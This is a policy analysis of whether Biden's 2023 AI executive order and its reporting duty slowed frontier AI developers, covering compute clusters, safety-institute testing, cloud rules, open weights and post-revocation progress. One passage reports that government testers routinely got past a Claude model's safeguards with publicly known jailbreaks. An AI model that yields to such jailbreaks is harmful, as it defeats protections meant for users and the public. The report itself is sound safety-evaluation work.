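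Grok 3 has the most suspicious timing. Musk had predicted its release for the end of 2024, and xAI released it four weeks after Trump revoked the order. But the main stage of its training ended only in early January, and models normally need weeks of further training and testing after that. Waiting for the revocation would also have gained xAI very little, at most freedom from having to report its test results. Its duty to report the training run had begun long before, and the order would have let it release the model at any time.

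### Colossus, from bare floor to training run

Companies could also have held back on construction. xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, is a good test of this because it was by most accounts the largest cluster of its time, and xAI built it entirely while the order was in force.

Musk announced on September 2, 2024, that xAI had brought Colossus, a system of 100,000 H100 chips, online in 122 days "from start to finish" (Fortune, 2024). That count would have started in early May, but Fortune also reports that xAI chose the Memphis site only in June, so it must include some earlier preparation. The chipmaker NVIDIA (2024) repeats the figure and adds that training began 19 days after the first rack of machines arrived. It says systems of this size usually take many months to years to build. Both companies were advertising, but even if they exaggerated considerably, xAI built Colossus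 remarkably quickly.

xAI's first 100,000 chips fell one percent short of the order's cluster threshold in 16-bit arithmetic. Musk said in the same post that the cluster would double to 200,000 chips within months, including 50,000 H200s. The work was under way by late October. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same peak arithmetic speed, so the enlarged cluster would reach about 2 × 10^20 operations a second, twice the threshold. The cluster also easily met the other conditions, since the machines stood on one site and NVIDIA lists network switches with ports of up to 800 gigabits a second, compared with the order's threshold of 100.

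The reporting duty (Federal Register, 2023) covered clusters still under development, so it applied to xAI while the company was installing the second half, whatever numerical precision BIS meant for the threshold. xAI still finished the expansion. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, counted roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s at the site the following September.

xAI did have to wait for one kind of permission. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the federally owned utility that supplies the region, approved 150 megawatts for the site only in November 2024, and xAI ran gas turbines in the meantime. A shortage of electricity is a much more ordinary reason for a late cluster than a form sent to the Commerce Department.

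Meta was building on the same scale. On October 30, 2024, a year after Biden signed the order, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was training its Llama 4 models on a cluster of more than 100,000 H100s. No frontier developer seems to have moved a training run abroad because of the order, although Chilson had warned that companies might do so.

### The AI Safety Institute's agreements

The nearest thing to a federal check on releases came from the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up within NIST after Biden signed the order. On August 29, 2024, the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that would give it access to their major new models before and after public release. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would study how to evaluate the models and suggest safety improvements.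 The announcement does not mention any power to approve a model or postpone its release.

The agreements were memorandums of understanding, which *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes as not legally binding. They also had a different basis from the reports to BIS. Section 4.1 of the order told NIST to develop guidance and benchmarks for testing AI, but it did not oblige any company to hand over a model. While the order stood, Google, Meta and xAI released their models without any such agreement with the US institute.

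Altman welcomed the arrangement, saying in a statement quoted by SC Media that it was important that testing before release "happens at the national level". He had another reason to praise a federal program, because OpenAI was then opposing a California bill on AI safety and arguing that such rules should come from Washington. Still, OpenAI is unlikely to have invited the institute in at that point if it had expected the institute to delay its products.

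OpenAI released o1-preview two weeks after the announcement. The institute published the results of two joint tests with the UK AI Safety Institute before Trump revoked the order.

| | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | October 22, 2024 | December 5, 2024 |
| Subjects tested | Biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, safeguards | Biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development |
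| Length of access | "Limited period" | "Limited period" |
| Developer received findings | Before release | Before release |
| Institutes published results | 28 days after release | 13 days after release |

The institutes did not say how many days the limited periods lasted. If access began no earlier than the American agreements, the US institute had access to Sonnet for at most 54 days and to o1 for at most 98. The actual periods were probably shorter.

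### What the institutes tested

Much of the testing was automatic. For the cyber tests of o1, the US institute used 40 challenges from hacking competitions. Its software sent the model a task and a list of tools, ran the model's proposed command on an isolated machine, returned the result, and prompted it for the next step. The model had ten attempts at each challenge and up to 100 messages per attempt. That is 400 attempts for each model, but computers can run many of them at once. Specialists then read the transcripts, with help from the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency.

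Preparation took more human effort. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report that staff first tried the tests on a practice set and fixed problems that hindered the model. The early version of o1 had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so they adjusted their software, ran the full set, found more problems, and ran everything again.

NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that o1 solved 45 percent of the 40 challenges, against 35 percent for the best earlier model tested. It solved three cryptography problems that no other model had. In most other respects it performed about as well as models already on the market, so the testers had no obvious reason to ask OpenAI to delay the release.

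The Sonnet test is more revealing because it found a weakness. The US institute used publicly known jailbreaks to get around the model's built-in safeguards in most cases, and the British testers could get around them routinely. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that Anthropic had the institutes' findings before it released the model. Officials took no known step to stop the release.

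A drug regulator that found a comparable problem could have refused approval until the manufacturer fixed it. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, since other companies' models had the same weakness and the new Sonnet was not much more capable than its rivals. Even so, if the tests had worked as informal approval, officials had a reason to withhold it here.

### Whether the releases waited

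Neither company published its original schedule, so the tests may have delayed the releases by a few days. But the details of both tests suggest that the release date limited the testing rather than the other way around. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) wrote in their Sonnet report that more time and resources would have allowed firmer conclusions. If they had been able to hold the model back, they could have taken that time.

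The institutes also tested o1 before OpenAI had finished it. Their version lacked some of the safeguards that OpenAI planned for the public one, so at least part of the testing ran alongside OpenAI's remaining work. OpenAI released o1 without waiting for the institutes to publish, and the *o1 System Card* (2024), the safety report that accompanied the launch, mentions the government tests without giving their results.

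Both technical reports warn readers not to treat the results as a sign that a model is "safe or appropriate for release". The warning fits everything else known about the tests, although an agency that was quietly issuing permits might have written the same sentence to protect itself.

Critics could still say that the agreements were voluntary only on paper. Thierer's argument about implicit threats applies to them as much as to the promises of July 2023, and the administration did want more testing. In October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum that directed the institute to test new frontier models, though also on a voluntary basis. If such pressure had delayed o1, the delay would be an effect of the administration's policy but not of the reporting duty, which companies had to obey whether or not they let the institute test anything.

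The British institute had more money and experience than the American one, but no more power. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) puts its budget at about ten times that of its American counterpart. The British government had asked developers for their models' weights, which the developers considered out of the question. It dropped the request when it became clear that a chat interface would be enough for the tests, and officials came to believe that they had to stay on good terms with the companies to keep their access. According to TIME's sources, the institute tested Gemini Ultra before release and found no significant new risks. Google may therefore have spent part of its two-month hold on a test by the British government rather than the American one. The institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, described the arrangement as a "purely voluntary regime".

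Companies could decline pre-release testing, and sometimes did. Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024 without letting the British institute test them first. Testing was still voluntary more than two years later, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the institute before launch, according to a Financial Times report summarized in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026).

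In April 2025, less than three months after the order was revoked, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. This is weak evidence that the order had been delaying releases, because Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) connects the change with competition, and OpenAI was running long tests before the order existed. The company spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023.

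### Products withheld from Europe

Companies can be quick to name a rule that keeps a product off the market. In June 2024 Apple said it would probably not offer Apple Intelligence, its new set of AI features, in the European Union that year. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to let competitors' products work with their own, and argued that complying might force it to weaken privacy and security. The features reached iPhones in the United States in October 2024 and those in the EU about five months later. Support for French, German and several other languages also arrived only then, so the law may not account for the whole gap.

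Meta made similar complaints about privacy law. In June 2024 it postponed its AI assistant in Europe after the Irish data protection regulator asked it to delay training models on Europeans' public posts. In July it told Axios that it would withhold its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because regulators there were unpredictable. In September the license for Llama 3.2 barred European companies and individuals from using the multimodal versions.

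These statements were partly a bargaining tactic. Apple and Meta wanted European officials to change how they applied the rules, and customers who missed out on a product might help persuade them. The companies may have exaggerated how much their decisions were due to the law. But Meta very likely received the BIS survey, which would mean it was also subject to Biden's order, and it did not make the same accusation in Washington.

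Differences between the European rules and section 4.2 explain much of this. The Digital Markets Act allows fines of up to 10 percent of a company's worldwide revenue, and European privacy law allows up to 4 percent. Regulators can also order a company to change a product or stop using data. Biden's order carried a maximum fine of $10,000, and companies could comply by reporting.

A delay in Europe is also much easier to see. Anyone could find the missing features by comparing a European iPhone with an American one. Section 4.2 applied to American developers wherever their customers lived, so a model delayed by the order would have been late everywhere, with no market for comparison.

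### What the companies' silence proves

No frontier developer seems to have said publicly that the order made it postpone, shrink or relocate a training run or a release. An obscure remark or a line in a securities filing may exist, but opponents of the order had good reason to find and publicize one. When House Republicans held a hearing on the subject, their witnesses described hypothetical developers, although a named model would have been stronger evidence.

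The draft regulation gave companies another opportunity to report delays. BIS invited comments in September 2024 and allowed companies to mark business secrets as confidential. A firm that didn't want to criticize the government in its own name could complain through a trade association. CCIA objected to the draft on behalf of its members but does not appear to have cited a delayed model. Other critics objected to the rule's design. Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) questioned the rule's use of computing thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*.

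The companies also had reasons not to disclose any delay the order caused. The federal government bought their products, investigated their mergers and controlled their exports. Several had appeared with Biden at the White House and promised to cooperate. Publicly blaming his order for a late model would have embarrassed them and might have revealed to competitors what they were training.

The confidentiality of the reports, which BIS promised again in its Federal Register notice, is a weaker explanation. It keeps outsiders from reading the reports, but it was meant to protect the companies, and any of them could still have said that compliance had delayed it by, say, three weeks.

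After January 20, 2025, developers also no longer had political reasons to keep quiet about any delay, which would still have been recent. They could please the new administration by blaming Biden's order, and that spring the White House asked for comments on how to remove burdens on AI companies. In its response, OpenAI argued about state laws, copyright and export controls, among other things, but does not seem to have named a model that the order had delayed.

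How much the silence proves depends on the length of the supposed delay. Suppose someone thought at first that there was a 20 percent chance that the order had delayed a major release by several months, and a 60 percent chance that news of such a delay would have come out by now. After hearing nothing, that person should lower the first figure to about 9 percent:

(0.2 × 0.4) ÷ (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8) ≈ 0.09.

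A company might not even notice a delay of a few days, so the chance of hearing about one might be only 10 percent. The same calculation then lowers the estimated probability of such a delay from 20 percent to 18. The starting figures are invented, but changing them would not much affect the conclusion that the absence of reports is fairly good evidence against a long delay and almost no evidence against a short one.

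BIS may hold better evidence. Section 4.2 required companies to describe planned training, so their answers to the January 2024 survey may include expected start dates. Comparing those with the actual start dates would show which runs started late, though not why. The DPA's confidentiality rules make it unlikely that anyone outside the government will be able to make this comparison.

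## Indirect effects on frontier developers

The reporting duty took up less than a page of the order, so the rest could have slowed frontier developers even if that duty did not. Chilson told Congress that the order was 88 times as long as the median executive order. He counted 136 deliverables, including 17 reports, 32 guidance documents and 11 proposed regulations. He expected these to affect software companies in three ways: agencies would set conditions when buying AI, apply their existing powers to it, and issue guidance that companies were formally free to ignore.

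The count reflects how much work Biden gave the agencies, but most of that work had little to do with training large models. For example, the Labor Department had to write best practices for employers, and the health department had to arrange quality checks for medical software. Chilson also objected to the order's definition of AI, which a former Microsoft executive thought broad enough to cover financial software from the 1980s. That breadth gave makers of ordinary software a reason to worry, but any definition would have covered frontier developers.

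The proposed regulations were not all burdens either. Chilson did not list his eleven, but the order, as published in the Federal Register, told agencies to continue or consider four immigration rulemakings to attract AI talent. The table lists the parts of the order most relevant to frontier developers, other than the reporting duty.

| Section | What officials had to do | What it could mean for a frontier developer |
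|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | Write guidance on testing and secure development | Voluntary standards |
| 4.2(c) and (d) | Propose rules for cloud providers | Checks and reports on foreign customers, if it rents out computing |
| 4.4(a) | Recommend ways to regulate models that could help make weapons of mass destruction | Nothing, unless the government acted on the advice |
| 4.6 | Consult the public on open-weight models and report | Nothing, unless the government acted on the advice |
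| 5.1 and 5.2 | Ease visas and fund research computing | Easier hiring |
| 5.3 | Promote competition, and encourage the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to consider new rules | Closer scrutiny of its business deals |

Critics expected the guidance to become mandatory. Section 4.3 of the order directed officials to take steps toward mandatory safety guidelines in one area, critical infrastructure such as power grids. Those rules would have bound infrastructure operators and affected developers only through the operators' demands. No agency or court seems to have used the order's guidance against a frontier developer before January 20, 2025, so an effect through this route is plausible but undocumented.

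In January 2024 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to hand over information about their investments and partnerships. Answering must have taken lawyers' time at several frontier developers. But it would be hard to attribute that work to the executive order, which only encouraged the FTC to consider acting. The commission is independent, used powers it already had, and had been investigating OpenAI since the summer of 2023, before Biden signed the order.

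### The cloud-customer rule

Foreign hackers and AI developers can rent computers from cloud companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security addressed this in a draft rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), which came out on January 29, 2024, three days after the survey of AI developers. Much of the rule carried out an order Trump signed on January 19, 2021, the day before he left office, telling Commerce to make American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers. Biden's order added reports on large training runs and extended the identity checks to foreign resellers of American cloud services. The legal basis was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a law on foreign threats, rather than the DPA.

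Before opening an account for a foreign customer, a provider would have had to collect a name, an address, payment details, a telephone number and the IP addresses used to access the account. It would also have had to verify the customer's identity, keep records for two years, and certify its program to Commerce annually. If it knew, or was aware of a high probability, that a foreign customer was training a large model that could help with cyberattacks, it would have had to report the customer and the training run.

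Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the order counted a customer's model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and was done on a cluster that met the 10^20 threshold. An American developer had to report if it met either threshold.

The draft would also have let Commerce, after an investigation, ban or restrict accounts for foreigners who repeatedly misused American cloud services, or for customers in countries where such misuse was common. Section 4.2(a) included no such power. The power came from Trump's order and applied to foreign customers, so it did not threaten an American developer's own training.

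The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated that the industry's yearly cost would be between $270,672 and $171.7 million, with one-time expenses spread over ten years. The range is wide mainly because BIS did not know how many companies sold or resold these services. It expected a report on a training run to take 20 minutes on average. Even the high estimate is only about 23% more than the $140 million that one training run at the order's threshold might cost, and most of it would have gone to checking customers' identities.

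Industry thought the true figure would be far higher. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members are mostly small and medium-sized hosting, cloud and domain-name companies, asked Commerce to withdraw the draft. It argued that the definition of a cloud service was so vague that it could include a blogging platform. BIS assumed 25 providers in its low estimate, while the census category the coalition considered the best match had over 17,000 companies. The coalition also pointed out that a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without checking all of them, including Americans.

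The coalition contrasted BIS's estimate of $39 per identity check with a survey in which banks spent $500 to $4,500 on each customer review. The comparison probably exaggerates the cost of the checks, because banks look into far more than a customer's identity and the survey came from Fenergo, a company that sells software for such reviews. The coalition had better support for its doubt that the checks would work, since the president's advisory committee on telecommunications had concluded in September 2023 that they were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign hackers.

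The Internet Infrastructure Coalition complained that Commerce had not said which AI models counted and planned to set the technical conditions without inviting comments. It added that providers cannot see what customers run on their machines, and asked that providers be allowed to rely on customers' own statements. The objection about visibility would have been strongest if Commerce had chosen a low threshold. A training run of 10^26 operations occupies thousands of chips for months, so a provider would certainly notice the customer, even if it might not know what the model could do.

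The draft rule could have imposed requirements on frontier developers as sellers or customers of cloud computing, but these would not have stopped a training run. BIS wrote that four large providers dominated the market, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft both rent out computing and develop models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing, so they would have had to show that they were American. Because the draft rule also looked at a customer's beneficial owners, a developer with a large foreign shareholder might have faced the full set of checks.

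The more serious possibility was that foreign customers would switch to non-US providers, as the coalition predicted, reducing the revenue that helps pay for new clusters. There is no sign that this happened. Amazon's cloud sales grew 19 percent in 2024, although a nonbinding draft was unlikely to drive many customers away.

The rule never took effect while Biden's order stood, so frontier developers did not have to comply with it. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 18, 2025, still lists it as a proposal. Revocation removed the instruction about training runs but left Trump's 2021 order in place, so Commerce could have finished the identity checks without the part about training runs. Some developers may have paid lawyers to study the draft, but this would have cost little.

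In November 2026, Commerce addressed the problem again with a stricter rule under a different law. Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips had apparently been free to rent them in other countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that under the new export rule, a supplier needs a license if it knows that its chips will give customers from China and certain other countries remote access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is about 760 H100s by the export rules' formula. Measured at 16-bit precision, the 2023 order's cluster threshold was more than 130 times higher, and crossing it required only a report.

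### Open-weight models

Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download. Others can then study the model, adapt it and run it on their own machines, but they can also remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall copies already downloaded. Section 4.6 of the order cited both the benefits and the risks, and did not restrict the publication of weights. It required the Commerce Department to consult the public and report to the president within 270 days.

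Three days after Biden signed the order, a group of technologists, academics and investors sent him an open letter calling the order a threat to open-source software, which they valued as competition for companies that keep their systems closed. The first signatory was Marc Andreessen, cofounder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Chilson, who cited the letter in his testimony, thought it unclear how the order applied to open-source systems and warned that compliance could be difficult for them.

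The reporting duty gave developers of open-weight models some reason for concern, because it covered who possessed a model's weights and how the developer protected them. A developer whose model anyone could download would have had to report that anyone could possess the weights and that it did not protect them. This was legal, but a company might have hesitated to report it to an agency worried about foreign adversaries. The order also called for "regulatory recommendations" on open weights, so the consultation could have ended in a proposal to restrict them.

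The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Commerce Department agency that ran the consultation, recommended in its July 30, 2024 report that the government not restrict open weights for the time being. The agency examined how much risk open weights add beyond what people can already do with closed models and other technology, and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to keep collecting and evaluating evidence and to be ready to act if the risks grew.

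American developers released the weights of large models before the agency gave this answer. xAI published Grok-1, a model with 314 billion parameters, on March 17, 2024, while the agency was still taking comments. NVIDIA published a 340-billion-parameter model in June. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B a week before the report appeared, and could easily have waited a few days if it had feared what Commerce might recommend.

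OpenAI is a possible exception, though competition explains Sam Altman's change of mind about open source better than the order's revocation does. OpenAI published no large language model's weights while the order was in force. On January 31, 2025, eleven days after the revocation, Altman wrote that the company had been on the wrong side of history about open source, and it released two open-weight models that August. But OpenAI had kept the weights of its main language models private since GPT-3 in 2020, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had published the weights of R1, a strong reasoning model, on the day Trump revoked the order.

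The size of OpenAI's open models is also evidence against the order as an explanation. OpenAI said the larger one took 2.1 million H100-hours to train. If the chips ran at 40 percent of full speed, that is about 3 × 10^24 operations, or 3 percent of the reporting threshold.

No US developer seems to have said that it withheld weights because of the order, and the open-weight releases of 2024 are inconsistent with a general chilling effect. None of those models reached the order's threshold, however, so they do not show what would have happened above it. The "AI diffusion" rule of January 2025, which covered the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights, gives some indication of the Biden administration's intentions.

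### Andreessen's meetings and the supply of money

Andreessen made a much more serious accusation in December 2024. He told the journalist Bari Weiss that he had attended "absolutely horrifying" meetings with officials in Washington that May. He said the officials told him that the government would control AI completely and would work with two or three large companies, which it would shield from competition. He said they also told him not to fund AI start-ups, because the government would not allow them to exist. According to Andreessen, when he objected that the mathematics behind AI was already public, they replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same again.

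Andreessen repeated the story to Ross Douthat of the New York Times in January 2025, describing the officials as very senior people in the White House. He said his business partner, Ben Horowitz, had gone to Washington with him. Andreessen did not name the officials, and none of them appears to have confirmed the remarks publicly. Nobody has published notes or a recording.

Andreessen also had a stake in the story, because his firm invests in AI start-ups and he was explaining why he had endorsed Trump. But he and Horowitz did announce their support for Trump in July 2024, two months after the meetings, and gave AI policy as one of their reasons, so something in Washington had evidently alarmed them. An official may have predicted that only a few companies would be able to afford frontier models, and Andreessen may have mistaken that prediction for a government plan.

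The administration's public position was nearly the opposite. The order called for a market in which small developers could compete, and it directed agencies to stop dominant firms from using their control of chips, computing power and data against rivals. The open-weights report, published two months after the meetings, did not recommend restricting the kind of software release that Andreessen said officials wanted to end. If officials said what he remembers, they were describing a policy the administration had not adopted and could not have carried out under the order, which gave no one the power to ban a start-up or classify mathematics.

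The threat of regulation can deter investors, but private investment in American AI companies rose 62 percent, from $67.2 billion in 2023 to $109.1 billion in 2024, according to Stanford University's annual AI Index. A few very large deals account for much of that increase, which could hide a shortage of funding for other companies. However, the number of American AI companies receiving funding for the first time also rose, from 897 to 1,073.

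Andreessen's firm kept investing in frontier developers, the sort of companies that officials had supposedly told him not to fund. It joined a $6 billion investment in xAI, which xAI announced in May 2024, the month of the meetings. In September it joined a $1 billion investment in Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had founded three months earlier to build advanced AI.

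Investment might have grown faster without the order, and no data set tracks founders who gave up after hearing such a story. One or two investors may well have turned cautious. But the investment figures are inconsistent with a general retreat from AI start-ups. Andreessen's account of the meetings is plausible but undocumented.

### Visas, research computing and other help

Frontier developers compete for a small number of specialists, many of them foreign, so easier immigration could have sped up their work. Section 5.1 of the order directed the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security to shorten visa processing, clarify the rules for people of extraordinary ability, and modernize the H-1B program, the main visa for skilled workers. It also directed the Labor Department to seek advice on which AI occupations were short of American workers.

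The departments carried out a good part of this, though most of it late:

- From January 2024 the State Department let up to 20,000 H-1B workers renew their visas without leaving the country, in a trial it had been planning before the order.
- On December 9, 2024, it shortened the list of countries whose exchange visitors may have to go home for two years before they can take a long-term job in the United States. China and India came off the list.
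- Homeland Security published its H-1B rule on December 18, and the rule took effect on January 17, 2025, three days before revocation.
- Homeland Security also issued clearer guidance in January 2025 on visas for people of extraordinary ability, with examples from AI and similar fields.
- The Labor Department asked for advice in December 2023 but had not updated its list of shortage occupations by the time Biden left office.

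The State Department's trial could have saved some engineers a trip abroad in 2024. The other changes came too late to affect models released under the order. They also didn't remove the largest obstacle, Congress's limit of 85,000 new H-1B visas a year for companies, which an executive order cannot raise. These measures could plausibly have helped frontier developers, but nobody seems to have counted the researchers they hired as a result.

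The order's main computing program, the National AI Research Resource, started on time. The National Science Foundation launched the pilot in January 2024 and announced the first 35 projects in May. It gave university researchers and others access to computers, data and models that they could not otherwise afford. The companies that agreed to contribute included the frontier developers Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. NVIDIA pledged $30 million in computing and other support, and Microsoft offered $20 million in computing credits. The companies may eventually hire some of the people trained on the donated computing, but that would take years.

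Section 5.3 offered small businesses advice and easier access to existing loan programs, and it offered up to $2 million in prizes to organizations that train AI start-ups. The full $2 million would have bought 80 H100s at $25,000 each.

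## What revocation removed and whether progress then sped up

On his first day in office, January 20, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14148, which revoked 67 executive orders, including Biden's AI order, and 11 presidential memoranda. Its statement of purpose criticizes diversity programs, border policy and climate regulation but does not mention AI (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). The revocation took effect at once, so developers no longer had to send reports under section 4.2.

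The government kept its legal power to require the reports. A president cannot repeal section 705 of the DPA, and the new order left agencies' statutory authority intact, so Commerce could have kept surveying AI developers if the new administration had wanted it to. The DPA's confidentiality rules also continued to protect the reports that companies had already filed. The legal basis for checking the identity of foreign cloud customers was the national emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama declared in 2015. Trump told the Speaker of the House in a letter of March 17 that this emergency remained in effect.

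Trump's list of rescinded actions did not include Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum, which had directed the AI Safety Institute to test new frontier models. Section 3 of Trump's order (Federal Register, 2025) gave the national security adviser 45 days to recommend which of Biden's security memoranda to rescind.

On January 23 Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which dealt only with AI. It set a policy of sustaining American dominance in the field and called for an action plan within 180 days. Section 5, printed in the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), required three White House advisers and the agencies to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify any action that conflicted with the new policy or might hinder it. The agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose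 to do so. If they couldn't do so immediately, they had to grant every exemption the law allowed in the meantime. Developers therefore had little reason to fear that duties from the old order would still bind them.

The same section gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, and the office replaced both in April. The administration does not seem to have published a list of the other actions the review identified.

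Trump's account of the revocation doesn't help measure how much Biden's order slowed developers. In a December 2025 order aimed at state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), he called Biden's order an "attempt to paralyze this industry". He also credited order 14179 with the revocation, although it came three days earlier, in order 14148. Neither of the January orders names a delayed model or gives a figure for the cost.

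### The proposed BIS rule after revocation

BIS seems never to have formally withdrawn its proposed rule. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech, US Persons Controls* (2024) reports that the rule was at the "prerule" stage in the mid-2024 regulatory agenda, a half-yearly list of the rules an agency is working on. BIS published the draft that September. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025), the spring 2025 agenda listed the rule at the "final rule" stage. That agenda came out only in September 2025, so the rule was still officially one step from completion more than seven months after Trump revoked the order that called for it.

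This probably means very little, because agencies often carry old text forward. In its *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal 2026, the Department of Commerce still wrote that it sought public comment "consistent with Executive Order 14094", which Trump had also revoked on January 20, 2025.

BIS could have finished the rule without Biden's order. The draft text, which AGORA reproduces, cites three authorities: the DPA, a 2012 order in which Obama delegated DPA powers to departments, and Biden's order. Revocation removed only the last. But later documents give no sign that BIS was still working on the rule. The Commerce Department's statement of priorities mentions export controls on AI but not the reporting rule. *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a 2026 summary of the department's agenda by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis &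 Rosenberg, doesn't list the rule as pending or withdrawn, though it covers only trade.

The *Regulatory Reform Report*, a list of deregulatory actions that agencies completed in fiscal 2025, does not include the rule either. Its only BIS entry concerns firearms licenses. Withdrawing a draft that never took effect might not count as deregulation, so the rule's absence does not prove that BIS had kept it.

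The reporting rule was only a proposal and bound nobody, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could ignore it. BIS did more to end Biden's AI diffusion rule. According to BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*, the bureau stopped enforcing that rule, then formally rescinded it through the November 2026 export rule on remote access to chips.

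No survey of frontier developers seems to have continued after revocation. BIS listed its frontier AI assessment as completed in 2025. BIS kept its general regulations for surveying the defense industrial base and could use them for another AI survey.

### What companies still had to do, or did anyway

Voluntary testing continued after the revocation. In June 2025 Commerce renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and kept it as the companies' contact for testing. That September, OpenAI and Anthropic described weaknesses in their systems that its staff had helped find. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements behind these tests did not provide for publishing the results and did not include every frontier developer. It also says the focus of federal policy appears to have shifted since the revocation from the safety of AI systems toward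 protecting them from threats such as cyberattacks.

The companies' safety policies never depended on the order. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, before Biden signed the order, OpenAI followed in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. OpenAI revised its policy in April 2025 and reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Relaxing them could speed up releases, but OpenAI tied that option to competitors' behavior, not to the end of federal reporting.

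The commitments that AI companies made to the White House in July 2023 also survived as promises. In March 2025 a watchdog group noticed that Anthropic had removed them from its website, and the company said it still stood by them.

The European Union and California soon imposed new reporting duties. From August 2, 2025, the EU required developers to notify the European Commission of new general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold. California adopted the 10^26 threshold in a law that took effect on January 1, 2026. It required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. They also had to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they used internally, normally every three months, which is close to the quarterly schedule in the BIS draft. The maximum penalty was $1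 million per violation, a hundred times the DPA's fine.

American developers were therefore free of this kind of compulsory reporting for only 194 days, from the revocation to the start of the European duty. The period after revocation also includes the clearest cases of the US government holding back frontier models. In one case, a June 2026 export directive took two Anthropic models offline, though ArentFox Schiff's *As the (Customs and Trade) World Turns* (2026) describes the directive as fully reversed within weeks. A comparison of the pace of AI before and after January 2025 can't treat the later period as unregulated.

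### The record score before and after

The best available measure for such a comparison is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score per model. Individual benchmarks are poorly suited to the job because the best models soon solve nearly all of an old one and almost none of a new one. Epoch gets around this by estimating a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark together, from the results of many models on many benchmarks:

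expected result = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s reflects how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If C equals D, the model should get half the available marks. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link the two tests. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

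The table gives the highest score on four dates. The rate is the gain since the previous date, converted to a full year.

| Date | Event | Record | Held by | Points a year since previous date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 30, 2023 | Biden signs the order | 125.8 | GPT-4 | |
| January 20, 2025 | Trump revokes it | 142.7 | o1 | 13.8 |
| August 7, 2025 | Release of GPT-5 | 150 | GPT-5 | 13.4 |
| September 3, 2026 | Rollout of GPT-6 Astra begins | 167 | GPT-6 Astra | 15.8 |

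Over the whole period after revocation, the record rose by 15 points a year, compared with nearly 14 while the order was in force. In the first 199 days, it rose at about the same rate as before, although companies had almost no compulsory reports to write and the end of the order might have released delayed work. The faster gains came later, after European reporting had begun.

Epoch did find an acceleration, but dated it to April 2024, five months after Biden signed the order and three months after BIS sent out its survey. Using data to December 2025, it estimated that the record had risen about 15 points a year since that April, about 90 percent faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of roughly 8. In a later analysis, with data to September 2026, Epoch gave a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024, four months before revocation.

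The one large change in the pace of AI progress came while the order was in force. This does not suggest that reporting made progress faster, but anyone who argues that the order held developers back has to explain the timing.

The choice of dates inflates the apparent gain under the order, because the score at signing was more out of date than the score at revocation. GPT-4 had held the record for 230 days when Biden signed the order, whereas o1 had held it for only 46 days when Trump revoked it. If we count from each model's release instead, the record rose by 9.8 points a year from GPT-4 to o1 and 13.9 from o1 to Astra, which looks like a substantial speed-up.

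But the slow stretch began in March 2023, more than seven months before the order was issued. If Epoch's date is right, it ended in the spring of 2024, nine months before the order was revoked.

### Training runs and clusters

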